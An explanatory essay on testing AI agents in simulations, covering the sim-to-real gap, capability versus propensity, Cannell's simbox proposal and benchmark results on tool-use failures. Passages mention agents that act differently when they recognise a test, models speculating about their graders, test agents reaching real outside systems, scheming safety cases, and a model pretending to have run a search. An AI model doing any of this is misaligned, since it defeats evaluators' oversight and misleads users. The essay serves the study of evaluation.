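# Testing AI agents in simulated environments: what simulation can and cannot replace in real-world evaluation

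## What a simulated test is and what it stands in for

A simulated test puts an AI agent in an artificial setting so that people can see what it does before its actions affect real customers, money or machinery. Developers run these tests to compare versions of an agent, estimate how often it will fail and look for dangerous behaviour. The settings include game worlds, physics engines, copies of office software and conversations in which a second AI system plays the customer.

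An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by observing, acting and observing again. An online shop, for example, might use one to handle refunds. When a customer writes that her headphones arrived broken, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the shop's returns policy, perhaps asks for a photograph, and then pays the refund, refuses it or hands the case to a member of staff. Most such agents today are built around a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. The agent's developers connect the model to tools, which in this example are the order database and the payment system.

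An agent's environment is everything that responds to its actions. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines it mathematically as a partially observable Markov decision process, which the refund case can illustrate. The state includes whether the headphones are broken and whether the parcel arrived twelve days ago or forty. The agent observes only part of that state, since it can read the delivery date but cannot see the headphones. Its actions are messages and tool calls. A transition rule sets how likely each action is to change the state in a given way, and a reward function scores the result.

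A simulated environment is an artificial setting that responds to the agent's actions in place of the real one. The simulator produces those responses and may be program code, a physics engine, a language model or a learned video model. Fidelity is how closely the simulated environment matches the real one in the respects that affect the result. In a simulated shop, for example, the colour of the website makes no difference to an agent that reads only text, but whether customers remember to give their order number matters a good deal.

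An evaluation consists of the tasks, the environment and the scoring rule. An evaluator can judge a single answer from a language model by whether it is correct. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that an agent has to be judged by whether it behaved correctly over time, under uncertainty and within its constraints. A refund agent might read three other customers' records before paying the right sum, and a check of the final payment alone would pass it. A failed test can also be misleading, because the fault may lie in an ambiguous task or broken test software rather than in the agent.

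The refund case is similar to τ-bench, a test that many developers already use. τ-bench gives an agent a shop's or an airline's database, a set of policies, and a customer played by a language model. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes 115 retail tasks, including returns of delivered orders, and 50 airline tasks. The agent succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's replies included the required information. The test involves no real money and no real customer who could complain later.

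Safety researchers built early test worlds for much simpler agents than today's. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) describes the approach of that time, which was to break the question of whether a system acts in line with human values into smaller properties, such as avoiding harmful side effects or allowing safe interruption, and check each in a simulated environment. The paper cites test suites that Leike and colleagues published in 2017 for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Roboticists were meanwhile struggling with machines that worked in simulation but performed poorly in the laboratory. As language models learned to use tools, researchers began testing them in simulated shops, offices and code repositories, and borrowed vocabulary from robotics to describe this work.

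### What is artificial

Simulated tests differ most in which part of the setting the builder has replaced.

A simulation may stand in for the physical world. A game comes with its own world. A physics engine computes how bodies move and touch, which works better for rigid objects than for cloth, liquids or people. A newer method uses a learned video model. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the company's Veo 2 video generator, trained further on robot data. Given the current camera images and the robot's planned movements, the model generates the frames that should follow, and the robot's control program, or policy, acts on those frames as if they came from its cameras. The refund agent doesn't need this kind of simulation because it doesn't handle physical objects.

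For an agent that works through tools, the builder copies the software instead. The order database holds invented orders, and the payment system records refunds without sending them. Engineers call this sealed-off copy a sandbox. Its code really runs, so a malformed query fails as it would in the shop. If nobody can rebuild the software, a language model can make up the tools' replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used this method for coding agents at OpenAI.

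Office software cannot supply the people in a simulated test. A user simulator is a language model prompted or trained to play the person the agent serves. It receives a short brief (for example, the customer's headphones are broken and she wants a refund, not a replacement) and writes the customer's side of the conversation.

In other tests, only the situation is artificial. Suppose the shop gives the agent two hundred refund files that its staff closed last year and compares the agent's decisions with theirs. The files and the work are real, but no customer is waiting, no colleague can explain the occasional exception, and a wrong decision affects no one. This is a simulated job test, in which an agent does work tasks without the organisation, customers or consequences of real work.

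Many tests mix these. τ-bench replaces both the software and the customer. A test that replays old conversations with a new agent keeps the real customer's words up to some point and simulates the rest. Li and colleagues classify environments differently, by whether explicit rules and code or a neural network produces the answers. Code gives feedback that an evaluator can verify, but it covers only what its author thought to write. A network can produce far more variety, but it can also produce things that make no sense. In one of the Veo videos, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling a different one.

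### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the same measure taken in simulation and in reality for the same agent. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, write it in this form, where π is the agent and ψ is any measure of its performance:

G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π)

When the measure is a success rate, a positive G means that the simulation overstated how good the agent is. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, extend the formula from robots to language-model agents and trace the gap to differences in observation, action, transition and reward. The formula requires the evaluator to apply the measure identically in simulation and in the real world, a condition that is easy to break. If a shop scores the simulation by the state of the database and the live service by customer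 satisfaction, the difference between the two scores is not a gap in this sense.

In this example, which uses invented round numbers, the shop tests three refund agents on simulated customers and then, at some expense, on real ones.

| Agent | Correct refunds in simulation | Correct refunds in reality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | +10 points |
| B | 80% | 70% | +10 points |
| C | 85% | 60% | +25 points |

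A and B lose the same amount, so the simulation overstates both but still ranks them correctly. C loses more, perhaps because it goes wrong whenever a customer leaves out the order number, which the simulated customers nearly always give. C beats B by 5 points in simulation but trails it by 10 in reality. In general, one agent's real lead over another equals its simulated lead minus the difference between their gaps (here 5 − 15 = −10). A ranking therefore stays correct even when the gap is large, provided the gap is about the same for every agent in the comparison.

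Measured success rates in simulation have been both higher and lower than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept τ-bench's agent and scoring but replaced its simulated customers with 451 people. They found that the simulated customers were too cooperative and gave too much of their information at the start, and that the agent's success rates were higher with them than with people. The human test was also partly artificial, because participants were paid to play a customer from a written brief and had none of their own money at stake. In the Veo study, predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

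A small average gap can also hide large errors that cancel out. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* that their video model underestimated the value of the kind of actions it had seen in training and overestimated the value of unfamiliar ones. They measured this against a conventional software simulator, so the finding shows how one simulator differs from another and is weaker evidence about real robots.

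### Rankings, levels and absences

A simulated test can support three kinds of claim, some harder to support than others. A ranking is a claim that agent A is better than agent B. A level, or rate, is a claim about how often something happens, such as that an agent gets 2% of refunds wrong. An absence is a claim that the agent will not do a certain thing, such as pay a refund into a stranger's account. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a paper on video models for testing robots, makes a similar distinction in examining whether simulated scores preserve the ranking, success prediction and risk profile found in reality.

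The evidence that simulators can rank agents correctly is fairly good, at least for robots. Choromanski and colleagues compared eight versions of a robot policy in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and the video model ranked them accurately. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that its learned simulator's ranking of eight policies closely matched a leaderboard of real-world trials. Both results have the limit that agent C illustrates. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), which surveys this work, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model, and developers often want to test just such unusual agents.

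Predicting the level of an agent's real score requires more, because the gap between simulated and real results has to be small or known. If earlier trials showed a gap of 10 points, the shop could subtract 10 from the next agent's score, but that only works if the next agent resembles A and B and not C. The OpenAI study shows how much the accuracy of the two kinds of claim can differ. Williams and colleagues replayed past ChatGPT conversations with a new model and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Its predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones, which is useful for deciding what to worry about but a poor basis for promising a customer 2%. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use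 the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2.

Even an accurate simulator can miss a failure that is rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the shop's agent pays the wrong person in one of every 5,000 refunds, both in simulation and in reality. The chance that it handles 1,000 simulated refunds without a mistake is (1 − 1/5,000)^1,000, or about 82%. If the shop then gives it 50,000 real refunds a month, it will pay the wrong person about ten times a month. The gap between the test result and the real error rate would be tiny (0% against 0.02%), so by that measure the test would look very accurate. Even with perfect fidelity, 1,000 clean runs support only the claim that the real rate is probably below about 3 in 1,000, which for this shop would still allow 150 wrong payments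 a month. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method, noting that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

More runs help reveal a failure only if the simulator contains the conditions that cause it. If an agent confuses customers who share a name and an address, but the copied database has no such pair, even ten million runs won't reveal the error. The Veo simulator has a similar limit. Its episodes last eight seconds, so it can rank policies on picking things up and putting them down, but it can't support a claim that a robot will never do harm during a minute of work.

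A simulated test can show that a danger is present. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", a simulated robot reached for the block and touched a person's hand. Researchers then staged the scene with real props and saw the unsafe behaviour again. One confirmed case like this is enough to prove that the agent can go wrong in that way, which no number of clean runs can rule out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a test can establish a lower limit on what a system can do, but never an upper limit. It gives the example of a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. With better surrounding software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt.

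When engineers in other fields claim that a system has no dangerous failures, they support the claim with more than tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists formal analysis, operating experience, design rationale and independent assessment as evidence used alongside testing. Google DeepMind had argued that its model could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims by stealth. The reviewers criticised the company for relying almost entirely on behavioural tests without arguing that such tests were enough.

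### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

"It will not do X" can mean that the agent is unable to do X or that it is not inclined to. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, distinguish capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. To test capability, evaluators tell the refund agent to resolve a difficult claim and count successes. To test propensity, they set up an ordinary shift and watch what the agent does without prompting, such as whether it pays an invalid claim because the customer is angry or says that it has checked the warehouse when it has not.

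The two also need different arithmetic. For ability, more is better. The usual model makes the chance of success σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the agent's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. That does not suit a trait like leniency. A refund agent with too little of it refuses valid claims, and one with too much pays everybody. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each task a lower limit l and an upper limit u and multiply two curves:

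P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and A is a constant that brings the peak to 1. Success is likely inside the band and less likely outside it. Tendencies estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and tendency and ability together predicted behaviour better than either alone. The experimenters had induced the tendencies by instructing the models to be, for example, more or less averse to risk, so the result shows that the method can detect induced tendencies. It is less certain that the method works equally well for tendencies an agent shows without such instructions.

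Simulation is better at testing what an agent can do, its capability, than what it tends to do. An agent that completes a difficult refund in a faithful copy of the shop's software has shown that it can, whatever the simulated customer was like. What it tends to do depends on its operating conditions, which the simulation replaces. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that simulated counterparties may not behave like those an agent meets in production, and that the less a deployer knows about the operating conditions, the more the evaluation has to rely on capability. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

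### Testing and training

The same environment can serve for testing and for training, since both need tasks, answers and a score. In a test, a person receives the score and the agent stays the same, while in training an algorithm uses the score to change the agent over many attempts so that it scores higher. A fault in the simulator therefore does more damage in training. If the simulated customers always give their order number, a test overstates the agent's success, but training produces an agent that has never had to ask for one. Zhou and colleagues warn that developers may optimise agents for simulated users in directions that real users do not need. Another test with the same simulated customers would not reveal the problem, because they would still give their order numbers.

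## Deciding whether to simulate: the case for simulated worlds

The shop could test its refund agent on a few real customers a day, with a member of staff watching, and avoid the sim-to-real gap. People still build simulated tests because mistakes in them hurt nobody, runs are cheap, and the evaluator can control the conditions and stage situations that rarely arise in ordinary business. Each advantage depends on a requirement that the evaluator should check before paying for the simulator.

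### What simulation offers and what it requires

A refund in the copied payment system moves no money, so the shop loses nothing even if the agent pays the wrong person a thousand times. This holds only if the world is sealed, meaning that no action inside it can reach a real system. A live password left in the copied database or an email tool that still sends is enough to break the seal, even if the agent isn't trying to escape. Seals failed in 2026, when agents under test reached the real systems of outside organisations. Sealing can also reduce fidelity. An agent without internet access can't open the courier's tracking page, so the builder must either write a fake page or test the agent with less information than it will have at work.

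One argument for simulation, familiar from reinforcement learning, is speed. Even an online recommendation service, which can change its software quickly, often needs approvals before it tries a new policy, according to *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025). A high-fidelity simulator allows millions of interactions even where the real system offers only recorded data. The essay is mainly about training, but an evaluator who wants to compare twenty versions of a refund agent faces the same delays. The argument holds only if a simulated run costs less than a real one. If a language model plays the customer, the shop pays for every message on both sides of the conversation, and running a thousand conversations at once shortens the wait without reducing the bill.

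Extra runs also reduce only sampling error, not the difference between simulated and real performance. Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of simulated cases. The standard error of that figure, roughly how far it is likely to be from the result of endless runs, is √(0.9 × 0.1/n) for n runs, or 3 percentage points for 100 runs and 0.3 for 10,000. If the agent's real success rate is 80%, the simulated figure is 10 points too high in both cases.

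In a real shop, no customer comes back to make the same complaint to a second agent. A simulator can restore the same starting state as often as the evaluator likes, and she can then change one thing, such as whether the parcel arrived 29 or 31 days ago, and see whether the decision changes. Giving two agents the same cases also makes a comparison more precise, because hard cases pull both scores down together. In general,

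Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where A and B are the two scores. If each agent succeeds in 80% of 200 separate cases, the standard error of the difference is 4 points. If both face the same 200 cases and their results have a correlation of 0.75, it falls to 2 points, which would otherwise take four times as many cases. The condition here is that the evaluator can really hold everything else still. A language model playing a customer words its complaint differently each time, so she needs several runs of each case. If she tells it to be angry, it may also forget to give the order number, and she has then changed two things.

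Simulation can also produce rare or dangerous situations on demand, provided someone has thought of them. The shop can add a hundred pairs of customers with the same name and address to its copied database, but the result describes only what happens once such a pair has turned up. To get an overall failure rate, the evaluator has to weight each situation s by how often it occurs:

P(failure) = Σ P(s) × P(failure given s)

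If the agent pays the wrong customer in 30 of 100 staged cases, and such a pair appears in one of every 2,000 refunds in the shop's real records, the expected rate of wrong payments is 0.3/2,000, or 1.5 per 10,000 refunds. The simulator provides the 30% error rate, but how often such pairs occur can only be learned from the real shop.

### Cannell's simbox

A shop can test a refund agent in either a real trial or a simulated one. Some researchers think developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn and do the range of intellectual work that people do, won't have that choice, because a single failure might cause irreversible harm. In a discussion of *Closing the feedback loop on AI safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant says an adequate sandbox for AGI looks intractable. Another replies that if a failed attempt could ruin everything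 within its reach, developers must either never fail or limit that reach, so any method that lets them learn from failure is a sandbox of some kind. This reply gives a reason to want a sandbox, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one.

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), the engineer Jacob Cannell proposed raising new agents from scratch in closed simulated worlds, which he calls simboxes, and observing how they treat one another. Developers would keep the agents from finding out that the worlds are simulated. The simplest simbox is a text role-playing game in which a language model describes the world to each agent. Later ones would resemble Minecraft, the block-building game, and eventually a photorealistic fantasy world with magic in place of technology. Magic would give the agents a hard subject that they have selfish reasons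 to master, and a spell could stand in for a dangerous invention such as a nuclear weapon. The developers would mainly be testing designs, meaning an agent's architecture and the way it learns. Once a design had done well in many simulated worlds, they would train a new agent of that design in the real world.

Cannell argues that developers should simulate AGI because states now simulate nuclear explosions instead of setting them off, carmakers simulate cars, and AGI is probably more dangerous than either. The comparison is a good reason to simulate, but it suggests more evidence than a simbox could provide. Weapons designers can check their programs against records of past explosions, and carmakers can check theirs by crashing a real car. Nobody has records of how general agents behave in the real world, so developers would get their first real results only after the release that the simbox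 was meant to make safe.

The proposal also assumes that alignment shows in behaviour. Cannell defines alignment as the degree to which one agent changes the world in the direction that others would choose if they could. The builders steer an agent into situations where its choice greatly affects other agents. Panels of human judges score what it does, and narrow AI systems learn to predict the judges' ratings so that many more cases can be scored. Information only flows out of the simbox, so the agents can't learn to please the judges. In the most demanding test, an agent that has won supreme power can either give up its own life to resurrect and empower all the others, or keep its power permanently while they stay dead. The developers could also copy the losing agents out of several worlds and ask each which winner's world it would rather live in.

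Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the proposal in *LOVE in a simbox* (2022), doubted that small worlds would reveal enough. A village might expose many kinds of psychopathy, but a test of how an agent treats outsiders needs a larger population. An agent that sees few resources may also be less ambitious than it would be in the real world. If the builders make the world look vast, the agent may try to build a planet-sized computer and could infer from its failure that something is wrong.

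Cannell replied that populations need little extra compute. Most of the compute goes to running the agents' minds, and efficient training already runs many agents that share most of their parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Video games have long generated enormous worlds with little compute, and the builders could design the world's physics to keep mind separate from matter, so that no machine inside could compute anything. McCluskey remained sceptical about the populations. Shared parameters also make the agents near-copies of one another, and an agent's kindness to its own copies is weak evidence of how it would treat strangers. Cannell acknowledges in the essay that copies living together make a poorer test and suggests spreading them over separate worlds, which would leave each world with a smaller population.

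Judges may also find it hard to tell what an action means. McCluskey expected a good simbox to show whether an agent would help others or try to conquer the world. Cannell answered that a fully aligned agent might conquer the world to stop unaligned agents from doing so, and that the real test is what it does afterwards. A whole simulated history might then yield only one informative decision. McCluskey also worried about agents that, like people, partly want to look kind. Such an agent might pass every easy test and still fail where nobody can see the difference. In his example, an agent might pressure someone to accept a digital copy of their mind before they were satisfied that it was faithful. Cannell would let the judges read the agents' thoughts, but McCluskey was unsure whether those thoughts would translate easily into English.

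### Keeping the agents ignorant

An agent that thinks someone is judging it has a reason to behave well, whatever its goals are. Cannell's simulated worlds therefore contain no computers, or even words for computation or simulation. The agents spend their whole lives inside, with senses that fit only the physics of their own world. He argues that intelligence can't make up for the missing knowledge, since a genius raised in a village in 400 BCE might at best become a Plato. He even worries about religion, because an agent that expects a god to reward altruism after death believes it is being tested. His builders would write belief systems without such a judgement. McCluskey took this as a sign that Cannell overestimates how closely AI systems will resemble humans.

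Keeping agents in a simbox ignorant of the outside world may take substantial resources. One commenter pointed out that current systems learn quickly because human civilisation has already produced their training data. Those data are full of humans, machine learning and simulations, so a simbox would have to generate a substitute. The commenter thought this would take resources closer to those for simulating a civilisation than a single agent. Cannell replied that an agent's data are its own experiences. He expected AGI to need about 20 years' worth, which copies learning in parallel could gather about 100 times faster. He cited an agent that reached expert level in Minecraft after training on the equivalent of ten years of human play.

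Cannell estimated that a project requiring N training runs without simboxes would ideally require N + 1 with them, the extra one being a real-world run once the design is ready. He put the cost of that run at under $10 million, based on a brain-sized model performing 10^16 operations a second for 10^9 seconds, or about 30 years.

This count assumes that a run inside a simbox costs no more than one outside. If an ordinary run costs c and the need for clean data multiplies that by k, the project costs (Nk + 1)c instead of Nc. With N = 50, simboxes add 2% to the bill if k = 1 and roughly triple it if k = 3. Cannell defended his estimate by asking the commenter to set aside language models and consider agents that learn in game worlds, as DeepMind's agents had done with Atari games. Developers of such agents already run their experiments in simulation, so k could well be close to 1.

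The language models behind most of today's agents, however, were trained on text that discusses how people test AI. OpenAI has published reasoning from one of its models that includes speculation about whether another language model or a keyword search will score its answer. Cannell thought the transformer, the architecture behind these models, was unlikely to reach AGI in its existing form. He also warned that an agent trained on much of the internet could spoil the test, and advised against trying it. His proposal therefore can't test existing models, and a developer who wanted to use it would have to train a new one without most of the text that makes current agents useful. Even the simplest simbox could leak, because the language model that describes the world was trained on text about computers and might mention one.

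Other critics doubt that a very capable agent would stay fooled, because reality has features they think no builder can fake. They argue that the real world is large enough to explain where the agent and its makers came from, and that it holds far more computing power than the agent uses. They add that a clever trade on a real stock market draws responses from a huge number of intelligent traders. McCluskey found this far-fetched. He wrote that humans can't tell a real stock market from a fake one without expertise in real ones, and that a simbox would lack the computing power to support a superhuman analyst. He also thought magic in the simulated world could explain the agent's origins coherently. Another commenter objected to relying on limited computing power, because an AI system that programs better than people might fit much more intelligence into the same hardware.

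The argument about unfakeable features is a stronger objection to a different plan, in which developers hope a released agent will keep behaving well because it suspects it is still being tested. Cannell's plan requires that agents inside the simbox have nothing to compare it with, and that the chosen design produce an equally altruistic agent when developers train it again outside. It doesn't require an agent to mistake reality for a simulation.

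### Carrying the result into the real world

Cannell argues that the physics of a simbox hardly matters, because intelligent agents learn whatever physics they meet and altruism doesn't depend on any particular kind. In the comments, he cites human empathy as an example. He says it works about as well as it did 2,000 years ago, on much the same genome, even though people now live in a very different world.

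Parts of Cannell's own essay count against this. He writes that training data matter most in determining what an agent becomes, and the final run in the real world replaces those data. He also wants to copy a mechanism he thinks evolution used, in which a crude inborn detector finds the right concept in the learning brain and attaches a motive to it. The detector works only if early experience stays close to what evolution prepared it for, and Cannell gives imprinting as an example of what happens when it doesn't. A design that reliably learned to care about villagers and wizards in simulation might come to care about something else if trained on the internet.

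Cannell's answer is to build enough scenarios to cover what the agent is likely to meet. He compares the simbox to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to measure progress in image recognition. ImageNet provided the test, but someone still had to invent a system that could pass it. Critics reply that, however good the design, the developers must also get the final run right on the first attempt. They also doubt that a simbox can show what happens when an agent makes itself more intelligent. Cannell suggested that a magic potion could represent an upgrade, which the developers would then apply to the agent. But they can only apply improvements they already know about, and the worrying ones are those an agent would discover for itself.

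McCluskey estimated a less than 1% chance that an agent would improve itself rapidly outside the simbox after failing to do so inside it, though he thought the possibility deserved more attention. He found the overall approach promising but expected it to fail by default, either because computing costs would make it uncompetitive or because developers would release their agents after too little testing.

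### A city of digital citizens

*CERN for AGI* (Bojić, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) drops the requirement of ignorance and proposes testing general AI in a virtual city full of "digital citizens", which are agents run by language models. The title compares the project's scale to that of the European physics laboratory. The citizens would move freely, choose their own activities and talk to one another, while researchers watched for undesirable behaviour and corrected it. Several general AI systems could take part, with those already considered trustworthy teaching and controlling the rest.

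The paper specifies the parts of the city and the theory behind each. A game engine such as Unity or Unreal would supply the physical setting. The Big Five, a model that describes personality along five dimensions, would make the citizens differ from one another. Computer vision would let them perceive the city, and game theory would guide their decisions. To choose these parts, Bojić and colleagues reviewed the literature, listed more than 200 theories and methods, and narrowed them down to ten by grouping similar ones and asking experts to review the selection. They also match safety concerns with theories in a table, pairing controllability, for instance, with the theory of reasoned action, which explains behaviour by people's attitudes and the expectations of those around them.

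The city was not built and no agent was run in it, so the paper offers no evidence that such a test can detect a badly aligned system. The paper also doesn't specify which measurements would count as a pass, or what result should lead a developer to withhold a model. The limitations it lists include the difficulty of reproducing real social life, turning social theories into working code, keeping bias out of the citizens and defining desirable behaviour. The plan also relies on trustworthy systems as controllers, but someone would have to establish by other means that those systems deserve the trust. A developer could use the paper as a list of components, but would still have to design the test.

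### Choosing between a simulation and a real trial

The decision depends on what the evaluator wants to claim, how much harm a failure in a real trial could do, and what real data she has or can safely collect. When failures are cheap and staff can reverse them, a small real trial often gives a better estimate of a rate than a large simulation. Even with unlimited runs, a simulation with a gap of G misses the real rate by G unless the evaluator can correct for it. A real trial of n cases typically misses it by √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the agent's real success rate. The two errors are equal when

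n = p(1 − p)/G²

For an agent with a real success rate of 80% and a gap of 10 points, n is 0.16/0.01, or 16. With more than 16 real refunds, the shop can expect a better estimate from its real trial than from any number of simulated refunds. If the gap is 2 points, n rises to 400. For a new agent, the shop can only guess the gap, G, from the gaps of earlier agents.

| Claim | Harm if a real trial goes wrong | Real data | Choice |
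|---|---|---|---|
| One agent is better than another | Small and reversible | Easy to collect | Simulate to drop weak versions, then compare the best on real cases |
| One agent is better than another | Serious | Results for similar agents in both settings | Simulate, then confirm the winner under close supervision |
| The agent fails at a certain rate | Small and reversible | Easy to collect | Run a real trial |
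| The agent fails at a certain rate | Serious | Records of how often each situation arises | Simulate each situation, weight the results by frequency and report a range |
| The agent can fail in a certain way | Any | None needed to start | Simulate, then reproduce any failure in a safe real setting |
| The agent will never do a certain thing | Serious or irreversible | Little or none | Simulate to look for reasons to stop, and rest any approval on other evidence |

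The shop can often move its problem to an easier row by limiting the harm. It might let the agent pay real refunds of up to $20 and send larger ones to staff, which keeps each mistake small while the shop collects real data. The developer of a general agent can't do this if the agent might cause irreversible harm on its first day outside the simbox. In that case, a clean record in the simbox doesn't justify a release, because there are no real results to check it against.

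## Building the environment: four ways it departs from reality

A simulation can't copy everything about a shop, so its builder needs a way to tell which omissions will distort the result. One useful checklist is the Markov decision process, the scheme of states, actions, transitions and rewards already applied to the refund agent. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the current state arose. So if the real shop refuses a third refund within a month, the simulated state must include a count of earlier refunds, or the simulation will approve claims that the shop would reject.

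Liu and colleagues identify four sources of the sim-to-real gap: what the agent sees, what it can do, how the world responds and what counts as success. They argue that roboticists met all four long ago and that agent developers are now rediscovering them. Their paper is a research agenda, so measurements have to come from other work. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave 21 language models 199 short tool-calling tasks, then repeated the tasks with 22 kinds of alteration. Each alteration imitates a fault reported by users of real agent software or documented in a published study. The two papers share two authors, so the second is not independent support for the first.

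### The four gaps

A simulated robot may be given the exact position of every object, while a real one has to rely on camera images that are noisy, late or partly blocked. The refund agent sees mostly text. Test builders tend to write complete, correctly spelled messages, but customers make typing errors, write in other languages or speak to software that transcribes them badly. An evaluator can expose this gap by altering the message without changing the correct action. In AgentRobustBench, typing errors and rewordings lowered every model's score by less than 5 percentage points. Speech can do more harm, as when an assistant mishears "Austin" and books a flight to Boston. In *BFCL Audio*, a set of about 6,200 spoken tasks with added noise, accents and stumbles, even the best system's results fell by about 10%.

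Simulated robots often choose from a few fixed movements and perform them perfectly, whereas real motors are imprecise and slow to respond. The refund agent acts through tools, and test builders usually supply a tidy set with distinct names. A real shop might have two payment systems that each offer a tool called "refund" but require different information. The evaluator can test for this by adding a tool with the right name and the wrong fields, or one that does nearly the same job. Such tools lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points for most models, although one of the largest lost no accuracy. Duplicate names can also break the software around the agent. In one reported fault, OpenAI's agent software froze when two servers offered it tools with the same name.

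The third gap is in how the environment responds to the agent's actions. Robot simulators get friction and mass slightly wrong. Every query to a simulated shop succeeds at once, but a real shop's database times out, its courier's system limits requests, and some replies arrive incomplete. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues made the first tool call in each task return an error and scored what the model did next. Accuracy fell by about 30 points. In 53% of the 808 such failures they examined from one small model, it made another call with the wrong tool or details. In nearly all the rest, it made no further call and often advised the user to try again later.

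Their scoring gives full credit for repeating the call correctly, which works better for a lookup than for a refund. A refund that times out may still have gone through, and an agent that repeats it will then pay the customer twice. The shop's own test should sometimes complete the refund before returning the error, and pass the agent only if the customer receives the money once.

The last gap is in what counts as success. A robot's simulated reward may leave out something that matters in use, and a test of an agent often checks only whether the final answer is right. The shop also cares whether the agent paid for eight courier lookups or kept the customer waiting for six minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest offering several tools that could do the job at different prices and speeds, some with misleading names or hidden fees. In AgentRobustBench, tests of this type lowered scores the most,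 by about 40 points. Models tended to pick a tool whose name suggested it was cheap or fast, even when its description gave a higher cost.

However, labels misled these models, and the test's definition of success stayed the same. A shop can check its own scoring for the gap by adding each run's cost and delay to the score and seeing whether the same agent still scores highest.

It is uncertain which gap does the most damage. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, tested seven models on 15,456 altered tasks and found that changes to what the tools returned, which they group with observation, did the most harm. This may be compatible with the AgentRobustBench result, because that benchmark's observation tests altered only the user's message and the tools' descriptions, and it counted a malformed reply as a transition error. Apart from OpenAI's o4-mini, the models in AgentRobustBench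 had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Size did not reliably help within that range. The 32-billion-parameter version of one model lost more than the 8-billion version to both tool errors and misleading information about cost.

The losses also come from tasks where the fault always occurs. If 2% of the shop's tool calls fail and a refund takes five calls, about 10% of refunds will include at least one failed call (1 − 0.98⁵). A 30-point loss on those refunds lowers the success rate across all refunds by about 3 points.

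### The right tool in the wrong language

Typing errors did little harm in these tests, but changing the language of the request can do a great deal. Liu and colleagues report the following error rates for five models given requests in four languages while the tools stayed in English.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
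| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

The figures come from charts in *Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues, 2026), which describes the original experiment. The later paper shares two of its authors and reports the same result, so it is not a second confirmation. The experiment used single-request tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard English test of tool use. GPT-5 translated the requests, and team members who spoke the languages checked the translations. A call counted as correct only if the tool, field names and field values exactly matched the reference answer.

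An agent can understand a request and still make an invalid call. Suppose a customer writes in Chinese that her headphones arrived damaged. The agent chooses the refund tool and enters the Chinese word for "damaged" as the reason, but the software accepts only the English word, so the call fails. Luo and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch caused most of the added errors in Chinese. When they translated requests into Chinese but left the words that belonged in the fields in English, errors fell substantially, and some models did at least as well as they had in English. This suggests that comprehension was not the main problem.

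In Igbo, by contrast, models seldom copied Igbo words into the fields but misunderstood more of the requests. Every model made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, so someone who looked only at the totals might wrongly conclude that the models understood Igbo better.

Strict scoring accounts for some of the increase. The team accepted translations of "queen-size bed" that meant only "large bed", but still required the model to produce the exact English phrase. Rewording the English requests also raised the error rate substantially, because the new words no longer matched the expected values. The rates in the table therefore apply to software that requires fixed English values. A refund form that accepted free text in any language would reject fewer of these calls.

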